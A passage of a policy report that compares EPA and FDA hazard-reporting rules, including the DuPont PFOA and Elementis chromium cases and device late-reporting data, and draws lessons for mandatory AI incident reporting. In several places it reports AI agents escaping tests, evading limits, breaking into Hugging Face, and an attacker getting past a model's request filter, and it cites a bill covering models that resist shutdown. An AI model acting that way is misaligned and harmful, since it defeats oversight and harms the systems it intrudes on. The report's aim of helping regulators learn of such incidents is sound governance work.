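EPA calculated the $183.8 million by charging the maximum penalty for every day from June 1981 to March 2001. It counted 5,709 days at $25,000 and 1,495 days at the inflation-adjusted rate of $27,500. The agency did not expect to collect close to that much.

DuPont was ready to argue that the human data only confirmed animal results it had already submitted. If a judge had decided that the company's silence did not directly disrupt EPA's work, the maximum for the first count would have fallen to about $6.1 million. DuPont could also have argued that EPA was entitled to penalties only for the five years before the complaint, which would have reduced the maximum to $16.6 million. If EPA had lost both arguments, the maximum would have been well under $1 million. EPA also faced some risk that a judge would dismiss the count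 because the agency had sued too late.

The second count had a different weakness, which came from the notices, letters, waivers and amendments EPA had issued during the audit program. DuPont argued that one of the waivers covered reports of environmental contamination, and the judge said she was having "great difficulty making sense of" how the documents fit together. EPA agreed to calculate the penalty for this count only from 1992 to 1996.

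Nakayama (2005), in *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order*, asked the Environmental Appeals Board to approve a settlement. DuPont would pay a $10.25 million penalty, less than 6% of the theoretical maximum for the first count alone. It would also spend $6.25 million on two projects: $5 million to test whether nine of its commercial products could break down into PFOA, and the rest on safer chemistry teaching in schools in Wood County, West Virginia.

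At the time, this was the largest administrative penalty EPA had obtained under any law. The previous record under Section 8(e) was the $1 million that several companies had paid in the audit program. EPA said companies had sent in significantly more information since the first complaint, but it gave no figures.

DuPont had joined the audit program and signed a settlement under it in October 1996. According to EPA's complaint, the company continued to withhold the 1981 evidence for more than four years after that, so the offer of limited penalties did not get it to report one of the most important findings in its files.

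### Elementis and the study that EPA did not need

The DuPont case was about information that EPA did not have. In the case of Elementis Chromium, which makes chromium chemicals, the agency already knew about the danger in general. Scientists had known for decades that workers who inhale hexavalent chromium are more likely to get lung cancer. The remaining questions were how much exposure is dangerous and how large the risk is in modern plants.

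An industry group that included Elementis commissioned the epidemiologist Kenneth Mundt to study four modern plants. The group was concerned that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) might lower the legal limit on workers' exposure. In October 2002, Elementis received the results, which showed more lung cancer among the most heavily exposed workers.

One company official, Joel Barnhart, decided that Elementis did not have to report the study. He did not check the law or EPA's guidance, or consult anyone else at the company. OSHA had publicly asked for this kind of data, but Elementis did not send it the study either. Over the next few years, the company criticized OSHA for relying on an earlier study by an EPA scientist, Herman Gibb, but did not mention that it had a newer one.

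EPA learned of the study in 2006 from the *Washington Post*. It issued a subpoena in 2008, received the study that November, and filed a complaint in 2010. In 2013 an administrative law judge imposed a penalty of $2,571,800 on the company for failing to report the study for 2,211 days. The total included an extra 10% for bad faith.

The Environmental Appeals Board reversed the decision in March 2015, although Elementis would have lost under the statute alone. Elementis had argued that only one sentence of the 153-page report, the one stating its conclusion, was reportable. The board agreed with EPA's enforcement staff that the law covered the entire study, including the data and methods. It also agreed that each day without reporting was a new violation, so the agency had not sued too late.

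The company won because EPA's guidance exempts corroborative information. The guidance defines the term unusually: a finding is corroborative unless it shows that a known effect is more serious than previously thought, or of a different kind, for example because it occurs at a lower dose. Mundt had found a statistically significant increase in cancer only at a cumulative exposure about 20 times the lowest level at which Gibb had found one. The Mundt study therefore counted as corroborative, even though the board accepted that it contained new and valuable information. The guidance does not bind companies, but the board decided that EPA could not penalize a company for following it.

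The board suggested that EPA could remove human studies, or all cancer studies, from the exemption. EPA does not seem to have done so. Its *Guidance Documents on Substantial Risk Notifications under TSCA* lists no documents later than January 2005.

### What a knowledge trigger can miss

The exemption for corroborative information would cause particular trouble for AI. Researchers have already documented many cases in which AI agents evaded their limits. Under a rule like EPA's, a developer whose new model escaped from a test could argue that the escape only confirmed a well-established problem. The developer would have to report the escape only if the behavior was more serious than before or of a new kind. Regulators might never learn how common the problem was in the newest models.

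EPA handles contamination differently, and that approach seems better to copy. A company may have to report a well-known pollutant when it appears at a new site, because evidence from one site does not necessarily corroborate evidence from another. Under a similar AI rule, a developer might have to report a known hazard when it appears in a new model.

A second weakness is that EPA cannot easily tell what a company knows. A fire or a broken crankset leaves evidence customers and investigators can see, but an unwelcome study can stay in a company's files for decades. EPA learned of DuPont's data from an opposing lawyer and of the Mundt study from a newspaper. AI test results would be just as easy to keep inside a company, which is another reason to give employees their own duty to report.

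Finally, Section 8(e) does not require anyone to search for information, so a company can avoid the duty to report by not investigating. EPA says that negligence or deliberate avoidance is no excuse and, like the CPSC, holds a company to what a careful company would have known. That standard probably covers a study the company has but never read, though it is much less clear that it covers a study nobody ordered.

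Elementis told the appeals board that a duty to report confirmatory studies would discourage companies from commissioning them. The board answered that Congress had created any such disincentive, and that the duty to report *new* risks was probably a bigger disincentive. Both points may be right, but the disincentive remains. An AI developer that tests its models thoroughly will find more to report than one that barely tests them, so a reporting duty triggered by knowledge of a risk would work better alongside a separate duty to test.

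## Medicines and medical devices: adverse-event reports to the FDA

Section 15(b) and Section 8(e) both require a company to judge whether its information suggests a serious risk. The FDA's rules for medicines and medical devices depend more on whether a harmful event has happened. When a drug company hears that someone has died while taking its product, it normally has to report the death even if it doubts that the drug caused it. AI developers often cannot explain why a model acted as it did, so a similar rule would spare them some difficult judgments, but it would also produce many more reports.

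### Medicines already on sale

The main rule for approved drugs is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*. It covers any harmful event associated with the use of a drug, including overdoses, withdrawal symptoms and cases where the drug did not work. If an event is both serious and unexpected, the company must report it within 15 calendar days of first receiving the information, wherever in the world the event happened.

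An event is serious if it:

- kills the patient or puts them at immediate risk of death
- puts them in the hospital, or keeps them there longer
- causes a lasting or significant disability
- causes a birth defect.

Other events can count if the patient may need treatment to prevent one of these outcomes. One example is an allergic reaction in the airways that needs intensive treatment in an emergency room.

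An event is unexpected if the drug's current label does not list it, even if pharmacologists predicted it from the way the drug works. An event is also unexpected if it is more severe or more specific than what the label lists. For example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the label mentions only hepatitis, and a stroke from a blood clot is unexpected if the label mentions only strokes in general.

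Events that are expected or not serious go into periodic reports, which a company files every quarter for three years after the drug's approval and once a year after that. In each report, the company analyzes the new cases and describes what it has done about them, such as changing the label.

A drug company still reports known side effects, just more slowly, so the rule avoids the gap that the Elementis case exposed in EPA's guidance. Under a similar AI rule, a developer could report a new kind of escape within days and include familiar kinds in a quarterly count, so the regulator could see whether the familiar kinds were becoming more common.

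Under the drug rule, a company that adds a side effect to the label no longer has to report each case to the FDA within 15 days. The nearest AI equivalent of a label is the system card, a document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and test results. If an AI law copied the drug rule, a developer might fill its system card with vague warnings so that few events would count as unexpected. The requirement that the warning match the event's severity and detail would limit this, because a card that mentioned occasional rule-breaking would not cover an attack on a hospital's network.

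Companies must investigate every 15-day case and send the FDA whatever else they learn. The report on each patient has fields for whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and whether it came back when they started again, which can help the agency judge whether the drug was the cause. As with reports to the CPSC, a company can deny that its report is an admission.

A distributor named on a drug's label can report serious adverse events to the company that holds the drug's approval, instead of to the FDA, if it does so within five calendar days. A similar rule might work for a business that builds a product on another company's AI model.

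### Medicines still in trials

Several of the AI incidents of 2026 happened while companies were testing models, so the FDA's rule for clinical trials may be a closer comparison. *IND safety reporting*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies to investigational new drugs, which companies are still testing on people. The trial's sponsor, often the company developing the drug, has seven calendar days to report an unexpected reaction that killed a patient or put them at immediate risk of death. It has 15 days to report other serious, unexpected reactions.

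The seven-day period starts when the sponsor first receives the information, but the 15-day period starts only when the sponsor decides that the information qualifies for a report. The sponsor must investigate promptly, but it can still delay a 15-day report somewhat by taking longer to decide.

During a trial, the investigator brochure takes the place of the label. The sponsor uses this document to tell the doctors running the trial what it knows about the drug. An event is unexpected unless the brochure links it to that particular drug, even if the brochure lists it as an effect of similar drugs.

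The sponsor reports a patient's reaction only if some evidence suggests that the drug caused it. The trial rule is more demanding on this point than the rule for approved drugs, probably because many patients in trials are already ill and get worse for other reasons. The evidence can be:

- a single case of a rare condition with a strong link to drugs, such as Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction
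- one or more cases of something unusual for the people taking the drug, such as a torn tendon
- a higher rate of an event among patients who took the drug than among those who did not.

A sponsor must also report results from animal or laboratory tests that suggest a significant risk to people, even if the drug has not yet hurt anyone. It must also report a clinically important rise in the rate of a serious reaction, even if the brochure already lists that reaction.

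The sponsor sends each 15-day report to the FDA and to every doctor running a trial of the drug, so the doctors can watch for the same reaction in their own patients. If several organizations were testing an AI model and it got past a safeguard at one of them, the developer could likewise alert the others, who could act on the warning.

### Medical devices

Device manufacturers have more time. The Code of Federal Regulations section *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires them to report within 30 calendar days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The same deadline applies to certain malfunctions that hurt nobody.

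The Code of Federal Regulations' *How does FDA define the terms used in this part?* treats a device manufacturer as aware of an event as soon as any employee is aware of it, so a repair technician's notes could be enough to start the reporting period. As written, this rule is stricter than those of the CPSC and EPA, which start the period only when the information reaches someone who can understand its significance.

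A device can contribute to an injury through its design, its labeling or a user's mistake. An AI rule with the same scope would cover an injury to someone who misread a chatbot's medical advice and took too much of a drug. The FDA defines "serious injury" more narrowly than the CPSC does. The injury must threaten the patient's life, cause permanent damage, or need treatment to prevent permanent damage, so a cut that needed a few stitches would often not qualify.

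The manufacturer must also investigate each event, which can mean contacting the hospital and testing the device. Section 8(e) has no such requirement. If information is still missing at the deadline, the manufacturer files what it has, explains the gap and sends a supplement later.

The deadline drops to five working days if the manufacturer learns that it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health (Code of Federal Regulations, *If I am a manufacturer, in which circumstances must I submit a five-day report?*). It can learn this from a single accident or from a trend across many reports. The FDA can also request five-day reports about a particular problem, and the manufacturer must then report every similar event within five working days for as long as the agency specifies. An AI regulator could use the same power after a first escape, without shortening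 the deadline for other kinds of incidents.

Another rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports of corrections and removals*, requires a manufacturer to report when it corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health. The AI equivalent would require a developer to report whenever it retrained or restricted a released model for safety reasons. This trigger is clear because a developer knows when it has changed a model, even if it is still debating how dangerous the model is.

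Importers, hospitals, nursing homes and outpatient clinics have their own reporting duties, but doctors' offices do not. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* lists who must report to whom.

| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Dangerous malfunction | Time allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturer | FDA | FDA | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | FDA and manufacturer | FDA and manufacturer | Manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
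| Hospital or similar facility | FDA and manufacturer | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty | 10 working days |

Hospitals also send the FDA an annual summary of the deaths and serious injuries they have reported. The agency could use these summaries to notice when a manufacturer has left something out, but more than 95% of reports come from manufacturers, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). If an AI law put a similar duty on the businesses using a model, the developer might still supply nearly all the reports.

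### Malfunctions as near misses

The malfunction rule requires manufacturers to report some near misses. Suppose an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient's vein, runs too fast and a nurse stops it before the patient is harmed. The manufacturer must report the malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury. A malfunction is any failure to meet the device's specifications or to perform as intended, and the specifications include every claim on the label.

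The drug rule is narrower. A reaction is life-threatening only if it put the patient at immediate risk of death as it occurred. A milder reaction does not qualify just because a more severe form might have been fatal.

The words "if it happened again" could cause problems when applied to AI. If a network filter had blocked the model that tried to submit visa applications, its developer could have argued that the filter would also block the next attempt, so a repeat was unlikely to harm anyone. The regulator would then hear about incidents where luck prevented harm, but not about attempts that a safeguard stopped. That may be reasonable for pumps, but for AI agents it could hide a growing tendency to test their limits, so an AI rule should probably make the attempt itself reportable.

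Compulsory near-miss reports also take up a lot of an agency's capacity. Malfunctions make up about 65% of the device reports in the study below. Since August 2018, the FDA has let eligible manufacturers submit quarterly summaries instead of some individual reports. An earlier summary program kept reports in a database that the public could not see.

### How often device makers report late

The best evidence on late reporting comes from Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*. They analyzed 4,432,548 initial reports that 3,028 manufacturers sent to MAUDE, the FDA's main database of device problems, from September 2019 to December 2022. For each report, they compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

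In the study, 71.0% of reports reached the FDA within 30 days of the manufacturer learning of the event. Another 4.5% took between 31 and 180 days, and 9.1% took longer. The remaining 15.5% had missing or invalid dates, some of which implied that the FDA had received the report before the manufacturer learned of the event.

| Type of event | Reports | Late reports | Share late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
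| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |
| Total | 4,432,548 | 600,497 | 13.5% |

The true shares are probably higher, since some of the undated reports must have been late. Leaving out all the undated reports raises the overall share to 16%. The BMJ Group press release *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* gives a figure of more than 1.2 million late reports, but that figure includes all 685,094 undated reports.

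Reports about riskier devices were late more often. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% of those about devices in the FDA's highest-risk class were late, compared with 6.9% in the lowest-risk class. Two-thirds of all late reports took more than six months, a delay that is hard to explain by a manufacturer needing a few extra days to check its facts.

Three manufacturers accounted for 54.8% of the late reports. Schneider puts Becton Dickinson's share at 25.2%, Medtronic's at 19.5% and Dentsply's at 10.1%. Thirteen devices accounted for 50.4% of the late reports, according to Medical Device Network. The average manufacturer's late-reporting rate was 23.4%, well above the rate for all reports combined, so companies that filed few reports were apparently also late quite often.

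Late reports also tended to arrive in large batches. One glucose monitor accounted for 7% of all late reports. Its manufacturer had steadily sent other reports on time, then submitted all the late ones in the month it recalled the device. Everhart told Schneider that the FDA does not seem able to prevent this kind of lateness.

Becton Dickinson told MedTech Dive that its reports came from a review of 2 million old service records after an inspection in March 2020, and that they were not delayed customer complaints. This does not make the reports timely, since the employees who wrote the records may have known about the events years before. But it shows a problem with ranking companies by how many late reports they file, since a company that searches its old records will look worse than one that never does.

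The researchers could not determine why manufacturers reported late. Some may have knowingly withheld information, while others may have been verifying events, though the rules allow a manufacturer to file an incomplete report and add to it later. The study could not count events that nobody reported or show whether late reports led to injuries. It also relies on dates that the manufacturers supplied, and some reports it counts as on time may have been late, because MAUDE does not show which were due within five days.

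Everhart and colleagues want the FDA to make manufacturers state when they learned of each event. They also suggest that the FDA or an outside organization publish a list of the companies or devices with the most late reports. In a linked editorial, W. B. Feldman and Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School argue for active surveillance, in which investigators look for safety problems in data from routine medical care instead of waiting for companies to report. They would keep MAUDE as a supplement. Active surveillance would be harder to arrange for AI because the records of what AI agents do are mostly held by developers and their customers, whereas hospitals and insurers hold medical data independently of device makers.

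### Penalties for failing to report

The FDA often responds to reporting failures with a warning letter, which describes the violations and demands a response but imposes no fine. If a drug company fails to make the required reports, the agency can also withdraw the drug's approval, ending its sales, but this is hard to do when many patients need the drug.

The government can also seize products or seek a consent decree, a court-approved agreement requiring a company to change its practices. Philips agreed to one in 2024. It had recalled more than 15 million sleep apnea machines and ventilators in 2021 because the foam inside them was breaking down. Journalists later found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA, according to MedTech Dive. The decree mainly concerned manufacturing rather than late reports, but it restricted Philips's sales of new machines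 in the United States until the company met the FDA's requirements.

In the most serious cases, prosecutors can bring criminal charges. A device counts as "misbranded" if its manufacturer has failed to file a required report, and selling a misbranded device is a crime.

Endovascular Technologies, a subsidiary of the device company Guidant, pleaded guilty to ten felonies in 2003. It made the Ancure system, which surgeons used to repair a bulge in the body's main artery. The company had reported 172 problems with the device to the FDA but left out 2,628 more, including 12 deaths. It agreed to pay $92.4 million in criminal and civil penalties. The investigation followed an anonymous letter from employees.

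Olympus Medical Systems, a Japanese maker of duodenoscopes, pleaded guilty in December 2018 and admitted that it had failed to file required reports about infections in Europe in 2012 and 2013. Duodenoscopes are flexible tubes that doctors pass down a patient's throat to examine the small intestine. The company agreed to pay $85 million, and a former senior executive also pleaded guilty.

Prosecutions like these are extremely rare compared with the 600,497 late reports that Everhart and colleagues counted over 40 months. Both companies had withheld information about patients who died or fell ill, and a manufacturer that is merely late with a malfunction report has little reason to fear criminal charges. Everhart and colleagues worry that weak enforcement leads manufacturers to believe the FDA will tolerate late reports. Injured patients have also sued companies for failing to report to the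 agency, with mixed results.

Enforcement may have become harder in 2025. The government laid off about 180 employees of the FDA's device center in February, though it later reinstated some, according to AHCJ, an association of health journalists. Everhart told the association that the cuts would very likely fall hardest on the people who monitor devices after approval.

In a letter dated March 5, 2026, the FDA warned Novo Nordisk, which makes Ozempic and Wegovy, about violations that inspectors had found at its New Jersey site (FDA, 2026). Some of the company's reports, due within 15 days, were more than 800 days late, according to BioSpace's *Novo hit with FDA warning letter for unreported Ozempic safety signals*. HealthDay's *FDA Warns Novo Nordisk Broke Safety Reporting Rules* (2026) says that Novo missed the deadline for reporting three deaths. One was a suicide that the company had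 still not reported when the FDA wrote the letter, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. None of this shows that the drugs caused the deaths, but the rule requires the company to report whether or not it thinks they did.

The letter also criticized Novo's written procedures, which in the FDA's view made reporting less likely. Drug companies must have procedures for receiving, evaluating and reporting adverse events, so the agency can object to bad procedures as well as to individual late reports. Novo has begun a plan to correct the problems, and told Reuters that the letter largely asks for more details about that plan (*Novo Nordisk receives FDA warning regarding US inspection in 2025*, 2026).

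The FDA took almost 13 months to issue its warning after the inspection ended on February 7, 2025 (Quartz, 2026), and Novo wrote to the agency eight times before it did. Still, the FDA found the missing reports by inspecting the company, as part of a monitoring program described in *Novo Nordisk gets FDA warning letter for adverse event reporting violations* (Eglovitch, 2026). An AI regulator with no right to inspect developers' records would often have to depend on luck, as the EPA did with DuPont.

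## The case for AI developers reporting hazards to an agency

The FDA found Novo Nordisk's missing reports because it could inspect the company and demand answers. Supporters of requiring AI developers to report hazards to an agency want a government body to have similar powers over developers, who know far more about their models than officials do. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) calls information "the lifeblood of good governance". *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, gives the example of Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and warned in 2023 testimony that advanced AI could create biosecurity risks. Officials had no way to check the warning because the company did not publish the internal studies behind it.

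### Ordering a remedy

Someone who reads a warning about an AI model can stop using it or watch it more closely, but they cannot retrain it or fix other companies' models with the same flaw. Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats*, calls for an agency that could address both problems. After an incident, it could examine the model and the developer's records, then order changes at every relevant developer, including those that had reported nothing.

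Ortega, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, describes a hypothetical case. An attacker uses a model to write deceptive emails to employees of an electricity grid, apparently hoping to shut the grid down. The developer discovers this and phones the agency six hours later. The agency warns the grid, checks that the attack has not happened yet, and passes the attacker's details to the police. Twenty days later it begins a full investigation and finds that the attacker used a new trick to get past the filter that screens requests. The agency writes a set of tests based on the trick, which all developers must then run before they release a model.

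Warning the grid operator directly would have achieved the first part of this. The last part requires legal powers and would protect people who never hear about the attack.

Nuclear regulators have used such powers. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started a research program that led to new fire-safety rules in 1980. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, it stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. However, an AI agency that took five years to write a rule, as the NRC did for fire safety, would be regulating models that few people still used.

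Companies may also behave better when they expect an agency to hear about their failures. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that state laws requiring companies to report data breaches to the attorney general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1%. States also require companies to notify the people whose data they lost, so the study does not show that notifying an agency would work on its own.

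### Combining reports from several companies

A company that sees one strange failure may reasonably treat it as a fluke. If three companies report the same failure to one agency, the agency has good reason to look for a common cause.

New York State requires hospitals to report serious errors. State officials analyzed reports of surgery on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body, and introduced new procedures in 2001. These errors fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003, according to *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024). Part of the fall could be chance. But most hospitals probably saw too few cases to learn much from their own records.

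The AI industry had a comparable experience in 2026. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, developers found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. An agency that had received the first report could have told every developer to search its logs and what to search for.

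Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that pooled incident reports are hard to interpret without usage figures. If one developer reports ten escapes and another reports two, the agency can't tell whose models escape at a higher rate unless it also knows how often each company's models ran. Developers would therefore have to report usage figures as well as incidents.

The reports also have to be comparable. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. To avoid the same problem with AI, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has drawn up a standard list of what reports should contain. It covers the type of incident, the harm and its severity, technical data, the people affected and the circumstances.

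### Keeping dangerous details confidential

A full account of how a model helped someone break into a network could also help the next attacker. A developer can include those details in a confidential report to an agency, but it will leave them out of a report it has to publish, and investigators will lose the most useful part.

Kolt and colleagues propose giving different recipients different information. Only the government would learn how a developer trains its models, what hardware it uses, and which known security flaws remain in its software. Test results, incidents, near misses and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that submit reports of their own. Copies for competitors could leave out the company's name, though the government would normally see it. A developer could also send its most sensitive findings to only some agencies, such as one that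 specializes in biosecurity.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a similar federal reporting hub, where only government agencies could see sensitive details of AI systems.

This argument justifies secrecy only for details that an attacker could use, and many reports contain few of them. News of the 20 visa applications, for instance, gave attackers little help. Wei and Heim point out that sharing security flaws carries risks, but that sharing safety hazards is essential for other companies to learn from them. They add that engineers can patch a security flaw but cannot so easily remove a model's tendency to misbehave. An agency that waited for a complete fix before publishing anything might therefore wait a long time.

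### Reporting early without admitting fault

If developers had to warn the public about every worrying test result, they would alarm customers over problems that might turn out to be nothing, and people would soon ignore the warnings. A report to an agency does less damage if the suspicion proves wrong. Both the CPSC and the FDA let a company report a problem while denying that its product is at fault. Supporters of agency notice conclude that the law can set a low threshold for reporting, so that the agency learns of hazards and near misses before anyone is hurt.

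Near misses are also far more common than serious harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents hurt nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A duty to report only major harm would have excluded almost all of these incidents.

The threshold for mandatory reporting can be low in the nuclear industry. In 2024 a power company in Connecticut told the NRC that a plant's secondary containment, a barrier that helps keep radiation in after a meltdown, had not worked for eight hours. The company had to report this even though there was no sign of a meltdown. An AI equivalent might be a monitoring system that stopped working overnight while agents were running, even if the agents did nothing wrong.

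A low trigger makes more work for the agency, which has to read every report. Gailmard and colleagues, who otherwise support a duty to notify an agency, want it to start with a short list of severe events, such as security breaches and failures that threaten safety. They worry that a broad rule would bury the important reports under trivial ones. The FDA's Sentinel program, which monitors products already on sale, also began with a few kinds of event and expanded later.

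The wording of the trigger matters as much as its level. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their reporting laws, and companies failed to report thefts in which the hackers had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

The argument also assumes that a report will not be used against the company that files it. If fines or lawsuits regularly follow, a low reporting threshold becomes costly for developers too. Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results could lead some developers to test less thoroughly, a problem that also came up in the Elementis case.

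### Who should report, and when

Dixon and Frase argue for three reporting channels. Companies would have to report certain incidents, other people in the industry could report voluntarily, and the public would have a simple way to report. They doubt that voluntary reports are enough. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 hospital errors and other harmful events between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from the state over a similar period. Part of the gap may exist because the voluntary system asked only about the most serious events.

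The public channel matters because developers do not see every hazard. If someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the company that trained it may never learn what it did. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang use this example to argue that laws aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, miss important dangers.

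However, members of the public rarely tell the government about faulty products. In a European Commission poll, people who had reported a faulty product had told the retailer or service provider in 81% of cases and a government agency in only 10%. An AI law would probably need to require businesses that sell AI services to pass on what their customers tell them.

The proposals differ most over what should trigger a report. Ortega would require a developer to write a "national security case" before releasing a model, using test results to argue that the model does not pose a threat such as helping amateurs carry out cyberattacks. After release, the developer would have to report "any event which weakens a claim" in the document, within 24 hours of discovering it.

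This approach would settle in advance many arguments about what is reportable. Its weakness is that a company would be tempted to make fewer claims in its document so that it had fewer events to report. The drug rule creates the opposite temptation, to list too many side effects. Ortega suggests that the agency could review each document and insist on certain broad claims, for example that the model does not create an unacceptable cyber risk.

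The proposal covers only models that the public can already use. It would not have required a report on the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI was running an internal test and one of the models involved was unreleased. Gailmard and colleagues also focus on what happens after release. Both papers date from 2025, and the incidents of 2026 suggest that the duty to report should begin earlier in a model's life than they proposed.

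### What GovAI recommends

The most recent of the main proposals tries to close that gap. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the research organization in September 2026, notes that several governments already require AI incident reports. Yet the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, government evaluators, AI companies and the victims. The brief makes seven recommendations:

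1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, testing and use inside the company.
3. Require independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to tell whose agent did something.
5. Specify which data developers must keep.
6. Test safe harbors, which spare companies some or all penalties if they report in a set way.
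7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

The fourth recommendation addresses the problem that the victim of an AI agent may not know which company was running it. Consumer products rarely have this problem, since a broken treadmill, for example, carries its maker's name. Hugging Face announced on July 16, 2026 that an autonomous agent had attacked it. OpenAI did not disclose that its own models were responsible until July 21, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

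The fifth recommendation follows from the third, because investigators cannot reconstruct an incident if the developer has deleted the agent's logs. Dixon and Frase had earlier suggested an AI equivalent of a flight recorder, which would save a snapshot of the model's technical data when something went wrong.

### Models from other industries

Wei and Heim compare reporting systems in nine industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They find that the systems differ in seven ways:

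- whether the purpose is to learn or to hold someone accountable
- who reports, and to whom
- whether the system covers safety, security or people's rights
- how close to actual harm an event must come
- whether reporting is compulsory
- who knows the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does next.

The first choice affects most of the others. Because fines can deter voluntary reports, Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both purposes may need two systems. In aviation, for example, airlines must report certain accidents to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), while pilots and other workers can report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them.

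The main proposals combine features from several industries. Some of the matches below are explicit borrowings and others are resemblances, especially for GovAI.

| Proposal | Features like consumer, chemical or medical reporting | Features like aviation or nuclear reporting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kolt and colleagues | Safe harbors modeled on environmental and financial law | A habit of sharing mistakes, as in aviation |
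| Dixon and Frase | Compulsory reports, based on the experience of hospitals | An independent board to investigate accidents, and automatic recorders |
| Ortega | A 24-hour reporting clock, like the CPSC's | Reports on weakened safeguards, and orders to the whole industry |
| Gailmard and colleagues | Compulsory reports from manufacturers and voluntary ones from others, as at the FDA | Protection for people who report, as in NASA's system |
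| Wei and Heim | Many kinds of reporter, as with pesticides | A separate recipient that is not a regulator |
| GovAI | Near-miss reports, like the FDA's malfunction rule, and plans to fix the problem, like the CPSC's | Independent investigations |

Consumer and medical rules are mainly useful as models for getting information out of companies. Aviation and nuclear power offer more ideas about how to use that information, which may be the harder part for AI.

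### When the agency cannot act

An agency gains little from a report it cannot understand or act on. The report might even do harm, because the developer would have met its legal duty and everyone else might assume the government was dealing with the problem.

The worry about the agency's capacity is realistic. Gailmard and colleagues compare the US AI Safety Institute's $10 million budget for fiscal 2024 with Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic. They describe the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as underfunded and understaffed. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) finds a similar weakness in a plan for CAISI to evaluate new models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline, so the check would be only as strong as CAISI's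 staff and tools. Ortega's proposal also depends heavily on a capable agency, but it leaves open whether the government could build one.

Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers responded to vague federal requirements by denying that defects existed and sending investigators confusing answers. One manufacturer later recalled vehicles for problems it had said were unrelated to safety. An AI agency without its own experts would have trouble challenging answers like these.

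Supporters can reasonably reply that an agency can do useful work without the power to issue orders. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began a pilot program in 2022 that warned more than 7,600 organizations about weaknesses in their systems, and those organizations fixed more than 3 million of the weaknesses. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, cannot make rules, but it passes its findings to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can.

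Agencies can also draw on outside experts. RADAR, a partnership between academics and regulators, found dangerous reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials had missed. And an AI agency would have few companies to watch closely. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers and thinks government staff might assess their models faster and more independently than private firms would.

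These replies show that a weak agency can pass on warnings and notice patterns. But the argument about remedies still fails if the agency cannot order them, and reporting to the agency then has a much smaller advantage over telling the people at risk directly.

A House bill from June 2026 would require frontier developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about an incident, including a model's attempt to evade control or resist shutdown, and could be fined up to $2 million, according to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026). A second bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, goes further by combining incident reports with independent audits and an emergency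 power for the government, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

### What the agency would need

Kolt and colleagues argue that any agency that receives these reports must keep secrets, understand the technology, have the resources and legal authority to respond, and be independent enough to do so impartially. They call this combination a new "muscle" that governments will have to develop.

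Independence may be the easiest of these to overlook. Regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports because a long list of failures makes them look bad too. According to Hoefer, in October 2026 the White House task force chose Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Department of War, to work out how AI companies should report incidents. An official responsible for developing military technology may have reasons not to slow AI down.

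To receive hazard reports on the scale supporters want, the agency also needs staff to answer the phone at night, and companies need a single place to report. The Coast Guard's National Response Center already offers this for oil spills and railroad accidents, and forwards each report to the right agency. After an incident, investigators need access to the model and its logs, and someone has to check that the developer made the changes it promised.

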